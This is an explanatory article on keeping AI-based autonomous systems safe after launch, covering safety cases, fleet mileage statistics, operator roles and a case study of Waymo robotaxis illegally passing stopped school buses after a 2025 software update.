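# Keeping AI-Based Autonomous Systems Safe After Market Entry, and the Changing Role of the Operator

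## What is an autonomous system, and who looks after it once it is in use?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts for long stretches without a person controlling each action. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which a passenger orders by phone and which drives with nobody at the wheel. Some factory robots, drones and medical devices are also autonomous systems. Engineers and regulators have long experience of judging whether a machine is safe enough to sell. It is a newer problem to judge whether the machine is still safe two years later, after many software updates and in streets that have changed, and it is not always clear who is responsible for doing this.

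Driverless machines are not new. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, which runs automatically and has a good safety record. But barriers keep people off its tracks, and a signalling system controls the other trains. Newer machines work among people, in places that change from moment to moment and that their sensors detect only partly. Their goals are also vaguer. The instruction "Drive from York to London" leaves out nearly everything that matters on the way. A human driver fills in the rest without thinking about it, but someone has to build that ability into a machine.

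McDermid's group, at the University of York, describes an autonomous system as a loop of four steps. A robotaxi, for example, senses its surroundings with cameras and other instruments, identifies what is there, such as a cyclist drifting left, decides what to do, and then steers or brakes. That changes the scene, and the loop starts again. In a road vehicle, the hardware and software that perform these steps make up the automated driving system, or ADS. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It counts as driving both corrections that take milliseconds, such as keeping within a lane, and choices that take seconds, such as whether to overtake, but not the choice of destination.

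Some of the four steps rely on learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. To teach the software to recognise a cyclist, for example, engineers show it a very large number of labelled images, and training adjusts the numbers inside it until it labels new images well enough. The method works on sights that no programmer thought of, but there is no written rule to check when the software mislabels one.

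The operating conditions, known in road-vehicle standards as the operational design domain, are the places, weather, speeds and traffic for which the firm designed and assessed the system. A robotaxi might be limited to one part of one city, below a certain speed and not in snow. When the car cannot continue normally, it needs a fallback, typically a stop in a safe place. Operating conditions matter because safety depends on where and how a machine is used, as well as on the machine itself. McDermid and colleagues point out that a humanoid robot that helps in a retirement home may be physically identical to one in a factory and still present different hazards.

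A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It starts from a broad claim, for instance that the taxi can carry passengers safely in this district by day and night. Narrower claims support it, such as that the car detects a pedestrian on a wet crossing early enough to stop. Each narrow claim rests on evidence such as test-track results, simulations or miles driven with a safety driver. The York group writes one case for the whole system and another for each learned component, and links them. It admits that its method does not specify how much evidence is enough, a weakness the method shares with the published standards.

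Market entry is the moment when a firm first sells a product, supplies it or puts it into service. The term in EU law is "placing on the market". The maker of a family car hands it over at this point, but a robotaxi firm that runs its own fleet keeps its cars after putting them into service.

### The older pattern and what it took for granted

Most product safety rules developed around the point when a product is handed over to its buyer. One example is type approval, the usual route for cars in Europe. According to the 2022 joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, an approval authority tests production samples of a vehicle and evaluates the manufacturer's measures for keeping later vehicles the same. The manufacturer may then build any number of vehicles of that type, as long as they continue to meet the requirements. After the sale, the owner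 is responsible for maintenance, such as replacing the tyres and having the brakes serviced, and is expected not to misuse the car.

Even after approval, carmakers recall faulty models, and makers of drugs and medical devices have to collect reports of harm. But these arrangements exist to catch exceptions. People generally expected a product that was safe when new to stay safe with maintenance.

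That expectation depends partly on a fixed design. If a car keeps the design the authority tested, the main thing that can change is its physical condition, which a mechanic can inspect. But a remote software update can change how every car in a fleet approaches a junction overnight. Learned components make such changes harder to judge. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper from the US Department of Defense and its research partners, note that many testing methods were developed for deterministic software, where engineers could reason from the code to the behaviour. With modern learned models, a small difference in the input can produce a very different output, and no one can test every condition.

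The older pattern also assumes that the product's use is known. Factory robots come closest to meeting this assumption. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the international standard for industrial robot installations, covers workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access and the people near the robot are working adults. It does not apply where children or passers-by can walk in. A robotaxi firm has no control over who steps into the road, even if it limits the districts and weather in which its cars drive.

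Trained people in charge, such as drivers, pilots and nurses, have always dealt with much of what designers failed to foresee, and the law has relied on them to do so. A car with an empty driving seat has no such person. The Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* describes proposals by two British commissions that would shift responsibility even when someone is in that seat. That person would no longer answer for how the car drives while its self-driving features are on. The company that obtained the authorisation would answer to the regulator instead. Bringing back a human supervisor does not necessarily help. McDermid's group suspects that systems in which a person and a machine share control may be riskier than fully automated ones, because people find it hard to supervise automation and to take over from it.

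These assumptions can fail one at a time. The Docklands railway has no one driving its trains, but its surroundings are controlled, and the old approach still worked. A diagnostic program that its maker never updates has a fixed design, but it may be used with patients and scanners unlike those in its training data. The robotaxi is the hard case because the assumptions of a fixed design, a known use and a trained person all fail at once.

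Rule-makers have begun to address safety after approval. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer must document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk over its whole lifetime on the vehicle. A draft UN regulation on automated driving goes further. In the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group says it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The draft is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

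### Frozen between releases, or learning all the time

When a firm releases a version of a robotaxi's software, it normally freezes the model, so the numbers that training produced stay the same until the next release. The car can still react to new scenes because the model computes each response from current sensor readings, but the calculation itself does not change. Engineers use recordings from the road to retrain the model, then test it and release the next version. Kapusta and colleagues distinguish this periodic retraining from online learning, in which the model keeps changing while in use.

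In medicine, a frozen model is called "locked". Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the US market were locked. Devices that modify themselves in real time are still rare in clinics, according to MedDeviceGuide, an industry guide.

Locked devices do get updates, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made these easier. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer set out future changes in a plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. Commenting on the previous version of the guidance, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) noted that a plan should set limits on automatic updates and state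 how often to expect them. It added that updating could range from occasional updates of mostly locked devices to continuous updating. So the FDA has not ruled out continuous learning, but manufacturers have mostly avoided it.

Freezing the model makes sense because evidence about safety always applies to a particular version of the software. The EU regulation provides for an identification number that the manufacturer assigns to a driving system's approval-relevant software, so that an inspector can establish which software a car is running. If each car kept learning on its own, two taxis that were identical on Monday might behave differently by Friday, and neither would match the version the engineers had tested. A frozen model avoids this problem, but it can become less accurate as present conditions diverge from its training data (engineers call this gap distribution shift). A mistake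 in a release also reaches every vehicle that installs it.

### Manufacturer, integrator, operator

People have to notice such a mistake, correct it, and decide whether the machines keep running in the meantime. This work is divided among three roles. The manufacturer designs the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The integrator builds it into a vehicle, a plant or a workflow. The operator is the organisation that runs it in service.

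The meaning of "operator" varies. In the ISO robot standard, operators are the people who work at the machine. In the EU regulation, a "transport service operator" is an organisation, and a "remote intervention operator" is a person outside the vehicle. That person may, for example, confirm a manoeuvre proposed by a stationary car, but may not drive the car. "Remote staff" is a clearer name for people in that position.

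| Role | Robotaxi (Waymo in Dallas) | Factory robot | Autonomous diagnostic device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Waymo for the driving system; a carmaker for the base vehicle | The firm that makes the robot arm | The firm that develops the software and obtains its authorisation |
| Integrator | Waymo, which combines its driving system with the car | A specialist firm, or the factory itself | A supplier or the hospital's own technical staff, who connect it to scanners and records |
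| Operator | Waymo, with Avis looking after the fleet | The factory owner | The hospital or clinic |

Waymo, the Alphabet company that supplies much of the public evidence on robotaxis, appears in every row of its column. The technology site Built In says that Waymo both develops and operates its taxis, which is broadly true, although other companies build the cars and help look after them. Asianet Newsable describes the Dallas fleet as Jaguar I-PACE electric cars equipped with Waymo's driving system, and the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds a newer model, the Ojai. Waymo announced in *Introducing our next city* (2025) that the car-rental group Avis would handle maintenance, vehicle readiness and the running of depots in Dallas, while Waymo sold the rides through its own app. According to the newsletter AV Fleet Tech, that service has since opened. Gullapalli (2025) reports that Waymo remains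 in charge of validating the driving system and of its performance, which is the part that matters most for safety. If a Waymo car behaves oddly, Waymo has the recording, the engineers who can change the software and the managers who can take the cars off the road.

Responsibility for a factory robot is more divided. ISO classes the robot as "partly completed machinery" when it leaves its maker. The integrator adds a gripper or a welding torch, a program for the task and any guards the task requires. Only then is there a complete machine whose risks can be assessed. The companion standard for the arm, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers hazards the maker can reasonably foresee and leaves those specific to the application, such as laser cutting, to the design of the installation. The factory is responsible for using the robot, and much of what it knows about the machine's limits comes from a handbook.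 Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says the integrator should supply this handbook, which should explain the whole installation and its purpose. A large factory may do its own integration, but often the maker, the integrator and the user are separate firms that know different things about the machine.

Hospitals are in a similar position with a diagnostic device. The FDA's change plans involve only the agency and the manufacturer. The hospital decides which patients the device examines and with which scanner, and its staff may be the first to notice that the results have become strange. The hospital depends on the manufacturer to retrain the model, but the manufacturer may never learn of a problem unless the hospital reports it or the contract gives the manufacturer access to the data.

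## Why can the case for safety not be closed at launch?

The safety case that a firm writes before launch contains what its engineers knew, or had good reason to expect, on that date. The argument for keeping it open afterwards has five premises:

1. Serious harm is too rare to measure before release.
2. The world contains situations that nobody listed.
3. The surroundings change.
4. Updates change the system itself.
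5. A growing fleet turns rare faults into regular events.

Changing streets and changing software prevent a firm from closing the case for safety even years after launch, because they make old evidence less relevant while new evidence is still coming in. If the only problems were limited mileage and rare events, the firm could close the case a few years late, once its cars had driven far enough and met enough unusual situations.

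### Deaths are too rare to count in advance

A test fleet that drives n miles without killing anyone could still have a true death rate above zero. If the rate is p deaths per mile, the chance of a record with no deaths is (1 − p)^n, which is very nearly e^(−pn) when p is small. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so after n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three".

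The usual benchmark is the American driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 273 million miles. A firm's cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of ordinary traffic.

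*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, made the same calculation using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in all by then. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. Even that would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers, on the generous assumption that they kill no one in those miles.

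Showing that the cars are better takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate the miles needed as n = λ((z₁ + z₂)/(λ₀ − λ))², where λ₀ is the human death rate and λ is the lower rate of the automated cars. The constants z₁ and z₂ (1.645 and 0.842) limit the chances of finding an improvement that does not exist and of missing a real one. For cars 20% safer than people, n is about 11 billion miles, and for cars 5% safer it is 215 billion. Small improvements take many more miles to prove because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates.

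The premise is much weaker for lesser harms. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate no worse than that of human drivers. Large differences also take fewer miles to detect than small ones. Waymo's public data page, *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. This is strong evidence, even though Waymo did the analysis itself, because it used crash reports that outsiders can check. But the evidence came from the driverless service, so nobody could have had it before launch.

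Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, although its total is now close to 273 million. The rule of three applies only to a record with no deaths. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for cars on city streets, because it includes motorcycles and large trucks.

Some specialists think counting miles is the wrong place to start. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock's method ignores everything about a car except its mileage. The contributor argues that nobody would build such a vehicle without extensive precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The objection is fair, and taking the precautions into account can reduce the number of miles a firm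 needs. But confidence from before launch comes from simulations, design reviews and track tests, which are only as good as the engineers' understanding of the conditions the car will meet on the road.

### What the engineers did not list

Testing before launch is always incomplete. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Warwick and the British self-driving firm Wayve, describes the operating domain as too large for exhaustive testing. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a sofa on a slip road, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. A car would meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. But a million miles of testing would produce only about 100 encounters, covering at most 1% of the kinds. Even if the engineers fixed every problem they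 saw, they would not know how the car handles the remaining 99% or more.

The defensible premise is only that some dangerous situations will be missing from the safety case at launch, whether or not someone could have predicted them. Habli, a safety engineer at York, points out in his slides *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* that almost all theories of safety treat accidents as rarely total surprises. Usually the information existed, but it was hard to find, complicated to analyse or low on somebody's list of priorities. This modest premise is also more useful than a stronger one, since a firm can collect information that already exists.

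### What changes after launch

Even a complete list would go out of date, because cities dig up roads, new kinds of scooter appear, and lenses get scratched. Kapusta and colleagues count sensor wear, material fatigue and changed inputs among the causes of drift, and conclude that a declaration of assurance has to depend on continuing work to maintain it.

The human benchmark also changes, so the claim that a robotaxi is safer than human drivers can become false without any change to the robotaxi. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts it at 1.15 in 2015 and 1.10 in 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99. First-quarter rates tend to be lower, but if that rate held, the required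 failure-free mileage would rise to about 303 million.

People also change how they run a machine. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, discusses a gradual form of this called "practical drift". Its example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its distance from the centreline from camera images. In clear weather on a large, dry runway, someone who wants to free the runway sooner might let the aircraft stray further from the line or make the software disengage later. Nothing goes wrong, so nobody sees a violation. After several such adjustments, the aircraft has less safety margin than the authorities approved, but this is hard to see from its clean record.

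A software release can do the same thing overnight. Because safety evidence is specific to the version that produced it, each release starts with few miles of its own. Waymo's total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Waymo*), so the fleet has since averaged a little under four million miles a week. If a fleet of that size received new software every four weeks, each version would drive about 16 million miles. Even if nobody died, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, some 17 times the human rate.

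Waymo pools all its releases in its crash statistics because, it explains, splitting the miles would weaken the analysis. It evaluates each new release separately before deployment. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced injuries so far, but it provides much weaker evidence about the newest release. Most updates presumably change little, in which case most of the old evidence still applies, but that claim needs its own support. The mailing-list contributor agrees with the safety researcher Philip Koopman that the assumption of no change is normally wrong, but still finds the mileage calculation useful, because a claim that fails even when every old mile counts was far too optimistic.

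### A rare fault in a large fleet

A fault that occurs once per million miles has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a 100,000-mile test programme. In a fleet that drives two million miles a week, the same fault appears about twice a week. At four million miles a week, even a fault that occurs once per 100 million miles appears about twice a year.

The risk to any one passenger is no higher than before. But the fault affects more people because every car running the same software release has it, whereas one tired driver's error is very little evidence of how the driver in the next lane will drive.

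NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report of one Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus. In its *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA judged the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents to be high, partly because the system was covering about two million miles a week.

A large fleet also helps engineers find faults, because it encounters rare situations soon enough for them to study. This requires someone to be looking and a safety case that specifies what to look for.

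### A safety case that stays open

Engineers have traditionally treated a safety case as something to finish. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the older view that if an argument needs an update once the system is in operation, it was invalid to begin with. This view works well for a fixed machine in fixed surroundings, because it discourages firms from launching on a promise to fix the argument later. It is less convincing when the argument was sound at launch and one of its assumptions has since stopped being true.

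*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, a paper on managing change, held that the safety case should be a "living argument" that always portrays the system's safety correctly. Later, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed a practical way to do this, using an example from aviation. Habli's slides on the paper describe a four-step cycle in which engineers identify the doubtful points in the argument and link each to something measurable, monitor those quantities in service, analyse whether the results still support the claims, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both.

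Some responses can be automatic. In one of Habli's examples, part of the argument assumes that traffic density stays below a set limit. If measurements show otherwise, a rule removes the parts of the argument that depend on that assumption. In another, when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence again.

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Denney and Pai also specify the exposure, such as the number of operations, over which events are counted. For their taxiing aircraft, the target is at most one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations. If a tenth of operations take place at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility, the threshold for those conditions is at most one departure per 100,000 such operations.

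Like a count of deaths, such an indicator becomes meaningful only after a great many operations. Denney and Pai therefore also set indicators for the individual protections, such as the number of times the neural network should have disengaged but didn't. These failures are more common than accidents. By Kalra and Paddock's method, 96 events are enough to estimate a rate to within about 20%. At one event per 10,000 miles, that takes under a million miles, which a fleet driving two million miles a week covers in less than four days. Using these events to predict a change in deaths requires a separate assumption that the two are linked, which has to be defended in the safety case.

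Applied to a robotaxi, the method might look like this:

| Claim in the safety case | Evidence from service | What would withdraw the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects a pedestrian on a wet crossing early enough to stop | Detection distances and hard braking in the fleet's recordings | More late detections than the threshold allows over a stated mileage |
| Traffic in the district stays below the density the engineers assumed | Traffic counts from the cars' sensors | Density above the limit |
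| A backup takes over when the main perception software fails | Failed handovers as a share of all handovers | A share above the threshold |
| The test results apply to the software now running | The version number and a list of changes | A release that alters the behaviour the tests covered |

A firm can sometimes withdraw a claim without stopping the service. If the evidence about wet crossings no longer holds, the firm might keep its cars off the road in rain while it works on a fix. But it can no longer rely on the claim, and it must review every higher-level claim that depended on it.

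Two standards contain versions of this idea. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case supported by safety performance indicators, and largely leaves the thresholds to the firm. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. It calls for the manufacturer to set up a process before release for monitoring the system in operation, so that it can evaluate newly discovered hazards and reduce the risk. The standard gives limited help with learned components, and participants in a 2024 seminar of industrial and academic experts called it notoriously ambiguous on the safety of machine learning (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*).

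The research is still at an early stage. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) try to keep evidence from design, operation and later changes in one traceable argument, because separate arguments adapt badly to updates. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) start from the causes of uncertainty in such arguments. They look for extensions to conventional methods that would bring AI-based systems closer to the integrity of older safety-critical ones, but expect these to close only part of the gap. Denney and Pai support their framework with illustrative numbers and a preliminary software tool, but this evidence does not show that it prevents accidents. There is also a practical obstacle, since Troubitsyna and colleagues report that firms and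 industries do not share a standard structure for safety cases, and that researchers disagree on whether a case is mainly a model for a computer to evaluate or a document for people to read.

### The public as test subjects

If a firm cannot finish the case for safety before launch, it does part of its testing on people who never agreed to take part. These include cyclists riding beside a robotaxi, who, unlike its passengers, did not choose to use it.

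Waymo has two replies. It cites a RAND study that modelled a choice between deploying cars only marginally safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones, and found that earlier deployment could prevent more harm. It also says that it assesses the hazards and the evidence before deploying, so that the system is already acceptably safe when it reaches the street. The second reply is better, because the RAND result depends on the cars being at least slightly safer than human drivers, and nobody can establish by test driving before launch that they cause fewer deaths.

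A firm can control how many people it exposes to risk while it is still unsure how safe its system is. The seminar experts discuss "bootstrapping", in which a record of miles without a crash gradually justifies more driving. The rule of three roughly shows how this could work. After n crash-free miles, the upper bound on the crash rate is 3/n per mile, so the expected number of crashes in the next m miles is at most 3m/n. After a million crash-free miles, the upper bound is 0.3 crashes if the firm drives another 100,000 miles, and 30 if it drives another ten million. This holds only while the software and the streets stay much the same, so the firm should expand more slowly after a big update or a move to a new city.

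Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies before widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also wanted rules with scheduled safety reviews, so that regulators could change the requirements as evidence came in. These measures would limit exposure to the risk and make it more likely that someone compensates the injured. But they do not obtain the cyclist's consent, so the objection still partly holds. The objection also applies to new human drivers, although a learner's mistakes do not spread to thousands of cars.

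### Frozen models, and cases that follow the product

A frozen model in a narrow setting needs much less of this. For example, a robot arm that does one task behind a fence, with software that nobody updates, is not part of a growing fleet and can encounter only a fairly short list of situations. Periodic inspection and a review when something changes may well be enough, and the older approach to safety cases suits the arm well.

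Even if a diagnostic program is frozen at launch, its patients and scanners can change, so the original evidence for its safety may no longer apply. Small clinics also learn little about rare faults from their own records. If a fault affects one scan in 100,000 and a clinic does 20 scans a day, the clinic will see it about once every 14 years. Closer monitoring would help little, so the clinic needs a manufacturer that combines reports from many sites.

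More worryingly, a firm that can revise its safety case every week can also revise it to fit whatever it is already running. When an indicator crosses its threshold, raising the threshold is cheaper than grounding the fleet, and an engineer under pressure can usually find a respectable reason to do so. Habli quotes the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which warned of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety". His slides also show checklist pages from a Boeing 757, first clean and then with pilots' annotations, to illustrate the gap between a written account and what people actually do.

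Supporters of dynamic safety cases have partial answers. In Chen and colleagues' method, engineers write "defeaters" into the case, which are explicit reasons a claim might be false, and must then answer each one or openly accept the remaining risk. Denney and Pai compare the current risk with a baseline approved before deployment, so a series of small, convenient changes still shows up as a departure from it. Both methods make it harder to lower the standard without noticing, but they do not stop a firm from lowering it knowingly if the same firm sets the baseline, collects the data and edits the argument. To prevent that, someone outside the firm has to hold a copy of the earlier version of the case and have the power to ask why it changed.

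## How did a routine update make robotaxis drive past stopped school buses?

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, its driver turns on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign. On an ordinary two-lane road, every state requires traffic in both directions to wait, as Blad (2026) explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped buses in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia. The company traced at least some of these incidents to a software release that had no obvious connection with buses.

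### A courtesy feature and a new way of predicting traffic

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which notified NHTSA of the recall, explains what went wrong. A robotaxi constantly predicts what the vehicles and people around it are about to do, and the release of 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's software makes these predictions. An older feature kept the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

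The courtesy feature and the new prediction method might well have each passed a review separately. Taxis ought to keep out of the way of buses, and Waymo reports that the feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release. Waymo does not describe the new prediction method, but software that predicts more readily that a bus will pull out could improve driving in most traffic and still trigger the courtesy feature at the wrong moment.

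Waymo changed the software so that it no longer ranks clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus, which suggests that this ranking was the underlying weakness. It had presumably been there for some time without causing harm, because the old predictions rarely made it relevant. Engineers who checked only the accuracy of the new predictions would have had no reason to find it. To catch such a fault, the safety case needs a claim about the whole car, such as "a car that has stopped for a school bus stays there until the bus's signals turn off." Someone also has to recheck that claim when a seemingly unrelated part changes.

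### Eight weeks from the first event to the last installation

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's field monitoring recorded the event, but engineers only later recognised it as the first known case of the fault.

On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped bus, paused, and then drove round the front of it, close to children getting off. A phone video spread online. Waymo said in its defence that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The incident prompted NHTSA to open investigation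 PE25013 on 17 October.

In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate of such events, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October an internal body, the Field Safety Committee, decided to send it out as a "hotfix", outside the normal release schedule. The committee also began analysing how much risk the fault added. After validating the fix, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December a second internal body, the Safety Board, reviewed the matter, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall.

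The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, all of which had run the faulty software. Waymo had finished installing the fix over two weeks earlier, so the recall changed nothing on the road. Waymo also had no other owners to notify, since it owned all the cars. In its filing, Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November and reported no collisions.

The last installation came eight weeks after the first known event, which is quick for a vehicle defect. In-service monitoring helped by recording the problem about a week after the wide release and three days before the first of those citations. It is less clear whether monitoring prompted Waymo to act. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the company responded only when public pressure began. Waymo's chronology does not settle the point, because it dates the engineers' analysis only to October, when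 the Atlanta video was already public.

### The school district asks Waymo to stop

Austin's school district had its own monitoring system. Since 2016, all its buses have carried cameras that record passing cars, and the district mails a ticket to the registered owner. By October, the cameras had caught Waymo vehicles 12 times. According to NewsNation, a district lawyer asked Waymo on 29 October to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem at once. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates".

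Austin ISD's next letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), dated 20 November, reported 19 violations in total, or about 1.5 a week. Five had happened since Waymo's reassurance. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

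The evidence did not yet support that conclusion. The latest of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish installing the fix until the 17th, so some or all of the five cars could still have been running the old software. But the district had good reason to feel misled, because Waymo had only begun installing the fix on 5 November, and a school lawyer could easily have taken the letter to mean that the cars were already fixed.

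The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had taken the cars off the road or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall in early December but refused to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). It said its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses.

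Koopman objects to this refusal, arguing that once Waymo knew its cars mishandled stopped school buses, it should have treated such buses as outside the conditions the system could manage. It could have stayed off the road at school times, avoided known bus routes, or put safety drivers back in the cars. Waymo took a similar step the following year, when it restricted freeway driving after problems at construction zones until it had found and addressed the causes (Waymo, 2026).

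Stopping during the two periods would have been expensive, because they add up to more than eight hours a day and include both rush hours. Nobody could have met the district's condition either, since no engineer can guarantee that a car will never break a traffic law. A short pause would have been much easier to justify, especially between 30 October and 17 November, when Waymo knew about the fault and some of its cars still had it. Waymo could then have run the new software with safety drivers at school times and shown the district the results before going driverless again.

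### Violations after every car had the fix

By early December the district had counted 20 violations, CBS News reported in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Blad writes that on 19 December a camera recorded a Waymo car moving through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. Two more incidents followed, on 12 and 14 January. In the first, the car moved off after remote staff wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. It opened its own investigation in January and had not finished it when it published this account in March.

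The district's total had reached 24 incidents by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Texas Tribune (2026) confirmed in March that no child had been hit in these incidents.

Waymo's filing shows that the December recall only reported the November update, so Koopman is wrong to count them as two failed repairs. His other criticism is better founded. Waymo's explanation concerns cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off too soon, but he points out that many of the cars in the videos never visibly stopped or slowed. NewsNation also describes cars that drove past a bus's first stop arm and then halted abruptly beside the bus.

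The counts suggest more than one cause as well:

| What was counted | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that Waymo linked to the fault | 12 | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Waymo |
| Violations on Austin's bus cameras | 19 | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | FOX 7 Austin |
| Violations on Austin's bus cameras | 24 | Start of the school year to mid-January 2026 | School Transportation News |
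| Violations recorded by Atlanta's schools | 9 | May 2025 to late January 2026 | Blad |

Even if all 12 of Waymo's citations came from Austin, its explanation doesn't cover seven of the district's first 19 violations. The August release also couldn't have caused any Atlanta violations from May. Waymo's November fix included other improvements to how the cars behave around stopped school buses, so the company evidently saw more to correct than how the software ranked two duties. The fix may have corrected that ranking but left other faults in place. Waymo installed it on every car, but only later encounters with school buses could show whether the violations would stop.

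The episode is strong evidence against the claim that Waymo's checks before a release will catch the loss of an ability its cars already had. Koopman goes further and calls it a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. That is too strong for the argument as a whole, because Waymo's low rate of serious crashes does not depend on school buses and none of these incidents led to a crash.

### The recall query

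On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. These vehicles all use the fifth-generation driving system and make up nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). The agency's filing, quoted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and places "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025. The filing lists eight citations from the Austin district, but the total is confidential.

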